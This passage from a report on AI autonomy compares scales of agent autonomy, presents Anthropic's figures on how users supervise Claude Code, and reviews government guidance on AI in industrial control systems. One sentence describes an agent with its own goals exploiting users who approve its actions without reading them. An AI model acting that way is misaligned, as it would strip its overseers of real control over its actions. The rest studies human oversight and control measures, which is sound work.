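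The five factors are harder to use than levels. SAE's six levels fit easily into a law or an owner's manual, whereas five factors with three scores each allow 243 combinations. Two assessors may score the same nurse's check differently, and a company that wants lenient requirements will be tempted to choose low scores. Kaber's finer-grained levels would create a similar burden. A regulator could keep levels for stating who is responsible for what, and ask companies to score the five factors in the safety analysis, with evidence for any low score.

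### AI agents

Levels are even harder to apply to AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and code editors to carry out tasks. The user can often change how closely to supervise an agent halfway through a job, whereas a train's manufacturer decides who watches the track.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It uses the same request to illustrate each level, asking an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

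| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and leads the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the plan and the tasks with the user, who can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Turns to the user only for approvals, logins or problems it can't solve |
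| 5 | Observer | Writes the whole report, while the user can only read a log or switch it off |

Several scales for agents now exist, and they use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares them and includes a scale that describes the AI as a "consultant" at Level 2 and a "collaborator" at Level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same two words for the user, in the opposite order. *Defining AI Agents* also finds a risk of over-reliance as early as Level 1, where requirements based on autonomy would be the least strict.

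Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still stop for approval before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that runs unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little power to do harm.

At Level 4, they worry mainly that users will approve actions without reading them, and that an agent with its own goals could exploit this. They note that a Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent if the only difference is one careless click. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless adopts their levels and calls for more rigorous governance at each higher level.

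Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment would require a new certificate. To find the level, evaluators would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually add human help until it succeeded often enough. This test is weak for safety purposes because a reckless agent that never asks for help and gets the tasks wrong would fail the first round, so it could receive a lower autonomy level than a careful agent that succeeds alone.

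### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of how supervision changes with experience. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software. By default, users must approve each of its actions, but they can switch to automatic approval.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
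| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance but step in more often while it works. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and intervening. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

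The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more errors. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. A safety analysis would need the share of harmful actions that users stopped, which Anthropic didn't measure. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

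Anthropic also had Claude rate about a million individual actions by customers' agents, with separate scores from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk but 2.9 for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The ratings are rough, because Claude was rating its own traffic and some of the actions may have been simulated, but they illustrate why autonomy can't be used as a measure of risk.

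Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where a developer can often undo a bad edit, and only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible. Supervision habits from programming are therefore a poor guide to supervising a chemical plant, where operators cannot undo an explosion.

Users can change an agent's level of automation at any time, so its requirements should be based on the highest level its settings allow. EASA likewise classifies an aircraft system by the highest level it can reach. If an agent offers automatic approval, its developer should assume that many users will turn it on.

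### Guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, agencies from seven governments, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The document has no scale of autonomy, and its firmest advice depends on the type of AI: language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. The agencies give this advice because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

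The warning also matters for systems that only advise, such as the maintenance chatbot that TR 5469's method leaves out, because false information can lead an operator to run equipment unsafely.

For AI that acts on equipment directly, the agencies recommend limiting its control unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also recommend:

- sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in
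- checking the AI's output against other sensors, or by sound, touch and smell
- setting limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control

CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend on AI may overlook problems the AI misses and lose the skill to run the plant without it. These risks weaken their own advice to rely on a person in the loop, and they don't explain how to test whether that person would catch an error. The separate sensors and the return to conventional control are more dependable because they can work even when the operator has stopped checking the AI.

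The guidance is voluntary. A plant that follows it could let a language model draft maintenance schedules on the office network, where the model can't reach the controls. If someone later gave the same model a login to the control system, the plant would need a new safety analysis because the model would have more authority.
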